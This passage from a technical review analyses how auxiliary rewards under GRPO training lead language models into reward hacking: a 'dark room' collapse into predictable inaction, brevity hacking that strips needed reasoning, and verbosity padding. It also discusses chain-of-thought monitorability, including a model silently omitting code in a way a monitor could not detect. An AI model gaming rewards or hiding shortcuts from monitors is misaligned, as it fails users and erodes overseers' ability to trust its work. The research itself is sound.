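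Unanimous groups are wasted computation only if the reward has no other varying term. *EP-GRPO* counts them as waste, totaling over 46 million tokens in its run. If the reward also included a small length penalty, each of these groups would produce a full-sized update toward shorter answers.

Dividing by the group's spread also keeps a length penalty strong as the policy's responses converge on similar lengths, when it would otherwise weaken. If eight correct responses range from 900 to 907 tokens, the shortest still gets an advantage of +1.46, nearly the same as when the lengths differed by 350 tokens. The penalty's effect fades only when the lengths are almost identical.

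Mistakes can limit how far the policy shortens its reasoning. If it starts to fail sometimes, its groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, and correctness dominates the update again. On a single prompt, this could hold the policy near the shortest length that still works. This limit is less reliable across prompts, because easy prompts that the policy still solves every time keep pushing it toward brevity, and it uses the same parameters for hard ones.

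An enlarged term can also be useful, depending on what it measures. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* adapted a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 30 competition problems. Adding one of its auxiliary scores raised average accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points. According to the paper, the score provides a signal in groups that would otherwise provide none.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

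The algebra is the same when c is 0. Most groups of eight fail completely once accuracy drops below about 8%. The share is 66% at 5% accuracy and 92% at 1%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* found that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point in its training runs, so the policy effectively stopped changing.

A small auxiliary term lets such a policy update again, but Wei and colleagues point out that the term then drives the whole update. For example, if the term favors shorter answers, the shortest of eight wrong answers of 900 to 1,250 tokens gets an advantage of +1.53.

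When every rollout in a group fails, mistakes caused by the auxiliary behavior no longer discourage it, because they don't change the outcome. If the behavior makes success less likely, more groups fail completely, and the auxiliary term supplies a larger share of the next update. This effect can reinforce itself in a policy that rarely succeeds to begin with.

### The Dark Room experiments

The most thorough test of this loop is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* by Wang (2026), an independent researcher. Some theories hold that the brain tries to minimize surprise, and the title refers to the puzzle of why animals then don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Wang found that GRPO can train a language model to do something very similar to sitting in that room.

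The study lists 74 training runs, and many of its predictions were registered before the runs finished. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The agent had up to 50 steps per task and earned a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Each group contained four rollouts.

At every step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. With Φₜ for the score at step t, the auxiliary reward was

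λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with λ usually 0.1. These differences add up to λ times the last score minus the first, so they could change a rollout's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The formula resembles the potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell, but their guarantee does not apply, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions.

The software also pooled the rewards of every step in the group, up to 200 values, and divided by the spread of that pool, instead of adding up each rollout's reward before comparing rollouts. This made the total misleading, because the differences cancel over a whole rollout but still vary from step to step. A pool this large also allows advantages of up to about 14, compared with 1.5 for four values. In groups where every rollout failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction.

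Every run that kept this reward throughout and used GRPO's division unmodified, without filtering out any groups, collapsed, except in a synthetic environment where the policy had almost no success to lose. There were eleven such runs, across all three model sizes. These are the main results for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Auxiliary reward | Normalization | Success |
|---|---|---|
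| None | With division | 49.5% |
| Prediction, λ = 0.1 | With division | 1.0% |
| Prediction, λ = 0.03 | With division | 0.0% |
| Prediction, λ = 0.01 | With division | 1.0% |
| Prediction, λ = 0.1 | Without division | 51.6% |
| None | Without division | 52.6% |
| Prediction, λ = 0.1 | With division, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random scores, same variance | With division | 23.4% |

Each figure is an average of the last six checks during training, with 32 games per check. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

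The 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.4% success at step 25, then declined, and solved nothing from step 85 onward. The largest model peaked at 40.6% and reached zero at step 65. The smallest had no early rise and reached zero at step 30. Wang had predicted that the largest model would take longest to collapse, and now suggests that the timing depends on how quickly a model learns the task relative to how quickly it learns to be predictable.

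Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy. It mostly stayed in one place until the game ended, visiting an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy policy of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Its predictions were perfect, and only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy policy.

The feedback loop is directly visible in two runs with larger groups. Early in the run with groups of eight, roughly half of the groups failed completely. That fraction later climbed to 100% and stayed there while success was zero. Success still reached zero with larger groups, at step 135 with groups of eight and at step 80 with groups of sixteen.

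### What caused the collapse

Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no effect. The largest advantages were about 7.2 at a λ of 0.1, 9.1 at 0.03 and 7.3 at 0.01, and all three runs collapsed. This is the expected result if dividing by the spread cancels λ, but the reward's 0.1 penalty for invalid actions could also explain it. That penalty varied within the same pool, and if it supplied most of the spread, changing λ would also have had little effect. Wang did not record how much each term contributed to the spread.

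The other runs provide better evidence. The baseline had the same penalty and the same division and did not collapse, so the penalty alone cannot be the cause. Removing only the division raised success from 1.0% to 51.6%, slightly above the baseline's 49.5%. A later evaluation on 140 games gave 52.9% and 42.9%, respectively. The prediction reward does not explain this result, because a run with neither the reward nor the division did as well or better. Dropping the all-fail groups while keeping the division also prevented collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step and left success about ten points below the baseline.

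Wang also tried other ways of computing advantages. GiGPO, which adds groups of individual steps but still divides by the spread within a group, collapsed. Three methods without that division did not collapse: proximal policy optimization, which uses a separate network for the baseline; RLOO, which compares each rollout with the mean of the others and does not divide; and REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread of the whole batch. REINFORCE++ reached 48.4% success, against 55.2% for its own baseline.

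The results were similar in WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial scores. With a small catalog, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division restored it to 59.4%. Strict all-fail groups do not form in WebShop because the main score is continuous. Wang attributes the drop to the main score varying so little within groups that the prediction reward dominated from the start.

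### Attempts to recover

None of Wang's attempts to revive a collapsed policy worked. The smallest model trained for another 120 steps without recovering. In another run, λ fell gradually to zero, but performance began to fall when λ was still about 0.068 and did not improve during roughly 30 final steps with almost no prediction reward.

Wang also resumed a collapsed run from step 125 without the division that had caused the collapse. The largest advantages fell to about 0.1, which confirmed that the amplification had stopped, but the success rate was zero at all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. By then every rollout failed, so the main reward did not vary and the policy could not learn from it how to succeed.

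When λ fell to zero faster, while success was still rising early in training, the policy avoided collapse and finished at 40.1%. Wang also devised an early-warning rule based on entropy, prediction accuracy and episode length.

### Variation over time

Wang argues that the danger of an auxiliary reward depends less on its size than on how long it keeps varying within groups. Once every rollout in a group receives the same auxiliary reward, there is no difference for the division to enlarge. But if the auxiliary reward keeps varying while the main reward does not, it will dominate throughout that period.

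Experiments with several other rewards tested this idea. One rewarded the agent for reporting confidence, and the agent quickly learned to do so every time. The reward stopped varying and the policy did not collapse, though its success rate on the 140-game evaluation was 38.6%, below the baseline average of 44.1%. Another rewarded only increases in prediction accuracy. This reward should have faded once the agent had mastered prediction, but the agent's accuracy leveled off at 0.92 and kept fluctuating, so it kept receiving the reward. Its success rate ended at 28.1% during training and 32.1% on the larger evaluation.

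The random scores in the table show that variation alone is harmful. They varied as much as the prediction reward, and success fell to 23.4% even though the agent could not influence them. The policy never settled into permanent failure, however. Permanent failure seems to require a reward the policy can learn to earn by doing something useless.

Even these two conditions do not reliably predict collapse. A reward for correctly recalling earlier information varied throughout training and the agent could control it, yet the policy scored 44.3% on the larger evaluation, level with the baseline. Wang acknowledges that this was a false positive and suggests that a full collapse also requires a degenerate behavior that maximizes the reward without hurting task performance, such as standing still in a predictable room.

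Training can also collapse without the division. Wang taught the same predictions through a separate supervised loss, which bypasses the advantage calculation. This was safe at 4 billion parameters, but at 8 billion, two of three runs fell to zero success, while the third reached 85.0% on the larger evaluation. Halving the loss's weight prevented the collapse in one of the failed configurations. The weight mattered here, as expected for a term that is not divided by the group's spread.

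Most of the individual comparisons rest on one run each, all the main runs used Qwen3 models, and training used a quarter of the usual budget for ALFWorld. The exact percentages and timings may not carry over to other models. But the gap between roughly 0% and 50% is far too large to be noise, and it appeared again in WebShop. The unusual pooling of steps probably made the advantages larger than in ordinary single-response training, where a group of four cannot produce an advantage of 7.

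### Cursor's choice for Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a commercial coding agent trained on groups of rollouts without dividing by the group's spread. According to the report, dividing would mean that when every rollout is equally correct, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted". This is the same problem as in the unanimous group, and the agent's reward includes terms for coding style, communication, tool use and length.

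The developers explain this decision but report no comparison run, so the report does not show how much the division would have harmed Composer 2. Still, they considered the problem serious enough to design around it when training a large commercial model.

The auxiliary terms still have some effect without the division. In the group of eight correct answers, the shortest gets an advantage of 0.00175 instead of 1.53, and mixed groups in the same batch easily outweigh it. If nearly every group became unanimous, Adam, the optimizer that Cursor uses, could restore some of the small term's effect because it scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. But Adam applies that scaling to the batch as a whole, so it cannot enlarge the length term in one group while leaving correctness unchanged in another.

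## Length penalties that make reasoning too short

Designers penalize length to remove unnecessary reasoning, but a model can earn the same reward by leaving out reasoning it needs, which is brevity hacking. The two look alike early in training, when responses get shorter and accuracy holds steady or rises. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several length-control methods on several base models and found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length in both mathematics and code. Brevity hacking begins at some length shorter than that.

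### What each kind of penalty rewards

| Form | Effect on the reward | What earns more | When the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Subtracts λ per token | Every token saved | When all lengths are equal |
| Threshold | Pays nothing for a response over the limit | Finishing within the limit | When every response fits |
| Relative to the group | Adds 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest) | Being shorter than the other rollouts | When all lengths are equal |
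| Exact target | Subtracts λ per token above or below a target | Hitting the target | At the target |

The group-relative formula comes from Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 model. It gives correct rollouts a length reward that runs from +0.5 for the shortest in the group to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong rollouts can receive the penalty but not the bonus. Because the formula divides by the range of lengths, eight correct responses of 900 to 907 tokens get the same spread of rewards as eight of 900 to 1,250. The term therefore keeps its full range as lengths converge, even before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

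Penalizing any deviation from the length a user requests, a method described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), has a different weakness. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts shopping searches, warns that a model can meet an exact length target by repeating itself.

Many designers apply the length penalty only to correct answers, so that a short wrong answer never earns a bonus. A large penalty can still discourage correct answers. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six rollouts are correct, and the length penalty lowers their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct rollout drops from 1 to −0.17, so the update makes that rollout less likely.

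Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, work out the general case. If n of G rollouts are correct, with an average length of L, then a correct rollout of length ℓ has this advantage before any division:

(1 − n/G) − λ(ℓ − (n/G)L)

The penalty compares each correct rollout's length with (n/G)L, where n is the number of correct rollouts, G is the total number of rollouts, and L is the average length of the correct ones. If two of eight rollouts are correct and they average 4,000 tokens, a correct rollout of exactly average length is treated as 3,000 tokens too long. At a λ of 0.0001, its advantage falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Peng and colleagues call this dilution, because the wrong answers lower the baseline.

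Under ordinary GRPO, dilution is less serious than it looks. The penalty shrinks both the gap between right and wrong rewards, from 1 to 0.6 in this example, and the standard deviation. If the two correct rollouts have the same length, dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantage to exactly what it was without the penalty. The advantage changes sign only when the penalties on correct answers differ by a large fraction of the correctness reward, as they do in the *DRPO* example.

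### A controlled study of penalties on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested whether penalizing the length of wrong answers causes collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems with standard GRPO, in groups of 16, for 1,200 steps. Leaving out a constant reward for format, a response of length ℓ under a limit L earned

correct: 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/L)

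wrong: −w(1 − ℓ/L)

Only w, the weight on wrong answers, changed between runs. They ran w = 0 twice with different random seeds. These are accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens:

| Step | w = 0, first seed | w = 0, second seed | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
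| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

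Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty's weight w was 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers. One of the two runs without this penalty also collapsed. Up to step 400, the runs that collapsed had seemed successful, with responses up to 50% shorter and almost no loss of accuracy.

Lee and colleagues explain the results with two pathways, the first of which involves wrong answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the difference in their rewards keeps the standard deviation at about 0.4 to 0.5, so the length of a wrong answer changes its advantage only slightly. But the change is always in the same direction, so it gradually shortens the reasoning over many steps. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized update, which speeds up the shortening. On problems that the model solves 20% of the time,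 this happens in about 2.8% of groups.

The bonus for correct answers can also make reasoning too short, even without a penalty on wrong ones. It always gives more reward to the shorter of two correct responses. If a training run shortens correct answers too much, accuracy falls.

### Do the advantages diverge?

In a group of two wrong rollouts with different lengths, one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the lengths differ by 4,000 tokens or by one. This is because each reward, r₁ or r₂, is |r₁ − r₂|/2 from the mean, and the standard deviation is also |r₁ − r₂|/2. The result contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim that all-wrong groups produce "explosive" updates because the advantage goes to infinity as the lengths converge and the standard deviation approaches zero. Their proof for a group of two reaches infinity only by shrinking the standard deviation while holding the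 difference in length fixed, which is impossible with two rollouts.

The largest possible advantage in a group of G rollouts is √(G − 1), or 3.87 for 16 rollouts. In ordinary training, a single correct answer among 15 wrong ones gets this advantage. The main problem, as with any length term in a unanimous group, is that the pressure on length does not weaken as the lengths converge. The advantages become zero only when all the lengths are equal.

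Lee and colleagues also tracked the share of groups with no variation in reward. It passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell in the collapsing runs and stayed below 35% in the stable ones. The share is therefore a useful warning sign, but groups with no variation can't produce explosive updates, because they produce no update.

A bigger reason to doubt the explanation is that the printed penalty for wrong answers, w(1 − ℓ/L), is largest for the shortest response, whereas the explanation assumes that longer wrong answers lose more. If the code matches the formula, the wrong-answer term in these runs rewarded length and cannot have caused the shortening.

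The timing of the collapse fits the printed formula better than the explanation. At step 600, the run with w = 0.01 averaged 1,598 tokens, compared with 1,823 for w = 0.05 and 2,912 for w = 0.10. Collapse also came later as the weight rose. We would expect this if the wrong-answer term counteracted the shortening, but with only one run per weight, it could be chance.

The study's comparison with GRPO-LEAD, an earlier method, supports the same conclusion. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 regardless of length, and it also collapsed, from 88.8% at step 200 to 55.8% at step 1,200, with 1,005 tokens. Lee and colleagues list it among the methods that penalize the length of wrong answers, but its formula contains no such penalty.

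All the collapsed runs had a bonus for short correct answers. Accuracy-only training, without the bonus, still scored 88.8% at step 1,000. The bonus also strongly influenced training in the collapsed runs. At 90% accuracy on a prompt, about 19% of groups of 16 answers are entirely correct, and at 95% about 44% are. In these entirely correct groups, the bonus supplies the whole training signal, whatever the value of w.

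The study therefore shows that a brevity bonus under standard GRPO can ruin a model within 1,200 steps, but it does not establish that the penalty on wrong answers was the cause. Four of the five runs in the table collapsed. Even if w made no difference, there was a 40% chance that the one run that didn't collapse would be one of the two with w = 0.

Even the surviving run did badly on harder tests, though it looked healthy on MATH-500. Its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad-style problems, fell from 55.3% to 33.2%, and the number of AIME 2025 problems it solved fell from nine to three out of 30.

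Training for accuracy alone, with no length term, shortened responses by 26%. One likely reason is that training capped reasoning at 8,192 tokens, and a response that hit the cap before reaching an answer earned nothing for correctness. *Cliff* (2026) offers another, showing that GRPO lengthens responses only when correct rollouts are longer than wrong ones and shortens them when wrong rollouts are longer. Wrong rollouts are commonly longer when a model rambles on problems it cannot solve.

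GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a short response counts for more. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this favors short correct answers and long wrong ones, but describes the effect as small in GRPO because the two biases roughly balance.

### The ACOER remedy

Lee and colleagues' solution, Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), gives a length bonus only to correct answers. The bonus depends on a response's length relative to a budget, which is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never less than 512 tokens. The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02 instead of 0.3. It rises by 2% per step while accuracy holds, falls by 5% per step if accuracy has dropped by more than two points over a 100-step window, and always stays between 0.01 and 0.50.

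The budget alone would not prevent over-shortening, because it follows the average length down and keeps setting a shorter target until it reaches its floor. The link to accuracy is a more plausible safeguard, since it reduces the pressure to shorten when accuracy drops. The low starting weight delays that pressure, but at 2% growth per step the weight could climb from 0.02 to 0.50 in about 163 steps.

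The results after 1,200 steps were good:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 88.4% | 5,553 | 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% | 78.1% | 7,958 | 3,509 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 55.3% | 9,579 | 5,177 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 13,298 | 8,922 |

The gain on AIME amounts to two problems. On the hardest level of MATH-500, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, so some of the reasoning that was cut was probably useful. Still, ACOER matched the untrained model on OlympiadBench with 46% fewer tokens, while the surviving run with a fixed bonus lost 22 points at nearly the same length.

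This result comes from a single training run on one small model. Training with a fixed bonus for correct answers also avoided collapse in one of two runs, by the MATH-500 criterion, so one success does not show that ACOER reliably prevents collapse.

### When the reasoning disappears

The team behind *RecGPT-Mobile-V2* saw a more complete loss of reasoning. Their model reads a shopper's recent activity, writes a short rationale and then predicts the next search. They trained several versions from the same starting point with different rewards:

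| Reward | Quality | Serious failures | Responses with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality and a fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Penalty only on good answers over a budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Full design | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

The fixed penalty applied to every response, good or bad. It seemed to work early in training, when quality was 72.8% and the median response used six reasoning tokens. With more training, the policy stopped reasoning and quality fell below its starting level.

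The predictions still read well, scoring 0.806 for expression compared with 0.764 from training on quality alone. But their score for being grounded in the shopper's behavior fell from 0.762 to 0.388, a decline that a reward measuring only fluency would not have reflected.

At one point the policy wrote a single token of reasoning. That token marked the switch to the final answer and did not contain a compressed rationale. When the team replaced it with a token from another response, quality changed by only 0.23 points, whereas deleting it lowered quality by 11.08 points.

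The version in the fourth row gated on quality and also stopped rewarding brevity below a fixed budget, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* nevertheless presents the recovery in that row as proof that gating on quality is the essential safeguard. The full design also sets a budget for each prompt from the lengths of its good answers, and it scales the quality score instead of subtracting from it. It ended with a median of 14 tokens and the highest quality of all the versions, so very short reasoning was not harmful in itself on this task.

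Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, found an even more extreme case in mathematics and science. They distinguish length collapse, in which responses get shorter while the reward keeps rising, from training collapse, in which length and reward both fall. Length collapse is harder to notice because the rising reward suggests that training is going well.

They added two published length rewards to GRPO training on Llama3.1-8B. One was the Kimi formula. The other was a cosine reward, which changes smoothly with length and has separate settings for right and wrong answers. Averaged over five benchmarks:

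| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.9% | 697 |
| GRPO with cosine reward | 9.5% | 9 |
| GRPO with Kimi reward | 13.3% | 98 |
| GRPO with conciseness reward model | 16.4% | 425 |

A nine-token response has room only for a boxed answer. Wang and colleagues show that Qwen2.5-7B, when trained with the cosine reward, also wrote only the solution set for an easy inequality. The answer was correct, so the reward did not discourage this. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%.

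In the remedy shown in the last row, a separate model scores conciseness, and its score affects the reward only when the answer is correct. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing that condition with an ordinary weighted sum lowered the correctness reward on validation problems by 9.8%. None of these runs used a KL penalty.

### Hard problems and easy ones

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty per token falls most heavily on hard problems, whose solutions are long, and is too weak to remove waste on easy ones. Their method, DDCA, compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another and multiplies the length term by the group's success rate, so the term almost vanishes on problems the model rarely solves.

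An ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained with and without the success-rate multiplier, supports the first half of the argument. Removing the multiplier left accuracy on MATH-500 unchanged but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%, back to the model's level before this training.

Their main results contradict the second half. These compare training on correctness alone with ordinary GRPO plus a fixed linear penalty:

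| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, GSM8K (easy) | 85.1% | 76.1% | 1,921 | 421 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, AIME 2025 (hard) | 25.0% | 23.3% | 11,202 | 10,160 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K (easy) | 87.2% | 77.2% | 1,424 | 224 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 (hard) | 30.8% | 27.5% | 7,994 | 6,437 |

The penalty was far too strong on easy problems. It lowered scores by nine or ten points on grade-school problems and by only two or three on competition problems.

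Dividing by the group's spread would produce this pattern, because easy problems yield many more all-correct groups than hard ones. The runs without a penalty used a different baseline and no division, so the comparison is imperfect. Peng and colleagues trained only on competition problems, so the brevity the models learned on the easier ones presumably carried over to GSM8K.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO-λ, which applies a length penalty only to the groups with the highest success rates, because penalizing every group can make accuracy collapse abruptly early in training. This protects hard problems, but it concentrates the penalty on the groups where dividing by the spread of rewards makes it strongest.

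### The case for blaming the optimizer

In *DLER*, an Nvidia paper that predates GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy falls when length is penalized because of poor optimization, and that the design of the penalty hardly matters. They chose the crudest penalty, truncation, which gives zero reward to any response over 4,000 tokens, and then changed how training used that reward.

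Under plain GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B steadily lost accuracy on AIME 2024 as its responses got shorter. Truncation made the rewards noisy because it suddenly turned many good but long responses into failures. Liu and colleagues divided by the spread of the whole batch instead of the group's spread. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3% higher than with GRPO, with responses of similar length.

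Clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping limit let training reinforce these words when they helped, and the policy kept exploring.

Finally, they dropped every prompt whose 16 rollouts all earned zero or all earned the full reward. Nearly half of the prompts were all-zero at the start, and close to 40% were all-correct later. Without this filter, responses shrank to about 2,000 tokens and stayed there, although the limit was 4,000. With the filter, responses shrank quickly and then grew again to use more of the limit.

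Liu and colleagues attribute the over-shortening to easy prompts dominating the batch. That explanation is incomplete, because under truncation a group whose responses are all correct contributes nothing to the update. Keeping such groups leaves fewer informative prompts in each batch, which may be the real cause. When response lengths vary, a hard limit also favors a policy that stays well below it.

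The full recipe cut length by 77% on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 69% on the 7-billion one. Both beat the earlier length-reduction methods in the comparison on accuracy, on all five benchmarks:

| Model | Average accuracy, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after | Average tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% → 56.7% | 29.8% → 34.4% | 10,499 → 2,466 |
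| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% → 69.7% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 7,747 → 2,405 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.4% → 73.4% | 66.4% → 63.5% | 5,996 → 2,735 |

These figures compare each model with itself before training, so they combine the benefit of extra practice on mathematics with any harm from the penalty. The strongest model had the least to gain from practice, and it lost almost three points on AIME even with a looser limit of 6,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this loss to the quality of public training data. They recovered it by adding back only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down to 70%, though this made responses somewhat longer.

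The paper's best evidence comes from testing its recipe with a cosine penalty and two other published length penalties. Models trained with the recipe had better combinations of accuracy and length than models trained without it. Changing the penalty only shifted the balance between accuracy and length.

### Reconciling the two views

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* kept standard GRPO and changed the penalty, while *DLER* mostly kept the penalty and changed the optimizer. Both papers report that their changes mattered. Both can be right if the harm occurs when the reward keeps favoring shorter answers, nothing else in the reward varies within a group, and the optimizer divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

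Truncation prevents this combination even under GRPO, because it treats correct answers of 500 and 3,900 tokens the same. The recipe in *DLER* also prevents it by dropping the division and the unanimous groups. ACOER keeps both and weakens the reward when accuracy falls. Lee and colleagues also report that threshold penalties were stable, but they mistakenly attribute this to a threshold having no slope. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts and never uses the slope, and the threshold in the GDPO experiments shortened responses drastically. A threshold is safer because the pressure to shorten responses ends once they are all within the limit.

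A direct test would train one model with and without a continuous bonus for short correct answers, and with and without division by the group's spread, using several seeds for each combination. If the optimizer's division causes the drop in accuracy, the bonus should be harmless without it, but if the bonus itself is the cause, adding it should lower accuracy with or without the division.

*Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, a research post by Luc Feron and a co-author, covers one of those combinations. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bounded penalty on correct answers only and did not divide by the group's spread. Reasoning shrank to as little as 15% of its original length, and they saw no collapse during training. But they struggled to shorten it further without damaging the model's abilities, so better optimization does not remove the limit on how short useful reasoning can be.

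### Is shorter reasoning harder to monitor?

Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch mistakes and misbehavior, so shorter reasoning could give them less information. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect this kind of oversight to weaken over time, but the few measurements so far are mixed.

Feron and a co-author measured faithfulness, or whether the reasoning states what drove the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. A second model then judged whether the reasoning included a statement that the model had relied on the hint. Faithfulness rose as training shortened the reasoning in all three models they tested. In the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, about 59% of the increase remained after they accounted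 for the change in length, and they have no explanation for it.

Arora and Zanette reported the opposite in 2025, after searching the reasoning for words such as "professor". Feron and the co-author reproduced most of those results and traced the disagreement to a difference in definition. Reasoning that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently reached passes a keyword search and fails the stricter test. Moving the hint to another part of the prompt also changed the rates a lot, so neither result is very robust.

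The same post found a shortcut that monitoring would miss. When asked to move one method out of a block of code and return the whole program, the penalized model often left out later methods that needed no changes. A judge reading its reasoning could not detect the omission, because the model never mentioned it. On a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the failures, the model had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. This shortcut was visible in the reasoning, and a prompt to work step by step brought back the original method.

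Longer reasoning is not always easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training with a longer context can reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. A length penalty that removed such passages could therefore make a model's reasoning easier to read but the model worse at its task.

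## Rewards that make answers longer

Training often lengthens a model's responses even when no one asked for longer ones. Some of the extra text is useful reasoning and some is padding. Earning a higher reward through padding is called verbosity hacking. Responses can grow because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, because there is an explicit reward for long reasoning, or because of the way the training loss averages over tokens.

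### A length term nobody wrote

If the preferred responses in a reward model's training data are usually longer, the reward model can learn to give responses higher scores because they are longer. The total reward then includes a length term with a weight that nobody chose.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. At the time, reinforcement learning for language models usually meant training on preferences. They trained Llama-7B with proximal policy optimization on general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and chat (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band.

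| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Preference labels that favor the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from responses moving into longer length bands, and only about 2% came from improvement within bands. The 2% is a rough figure because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share from improvement within bands rose to 15%.

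The last two rows show how a slight preference for length in the data became a strong one in the reward model. Always choosing the longer response would match only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, yet the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, which means length accounts for roughly half the variation in reward among answers to one prompt. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models barely learned most of the preference pairs, and that the pairs they did learn with confidence were mostly ones where the longer response was preferred.

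They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

R = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target, 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models acting as judges compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The length-only reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the learned reward. On Stack the figures were 59% and 58%, and on RLCD 64% and 63%.

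Another test makes it doubtful that the judges simply liked long answers. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must have improved something else. Singhal and colleagues suspect the improvement came from the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive text. Without it, the length-only reward won 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the learned reward models than about the judges, since those models added almost nothing to a length target and a KL penalty.

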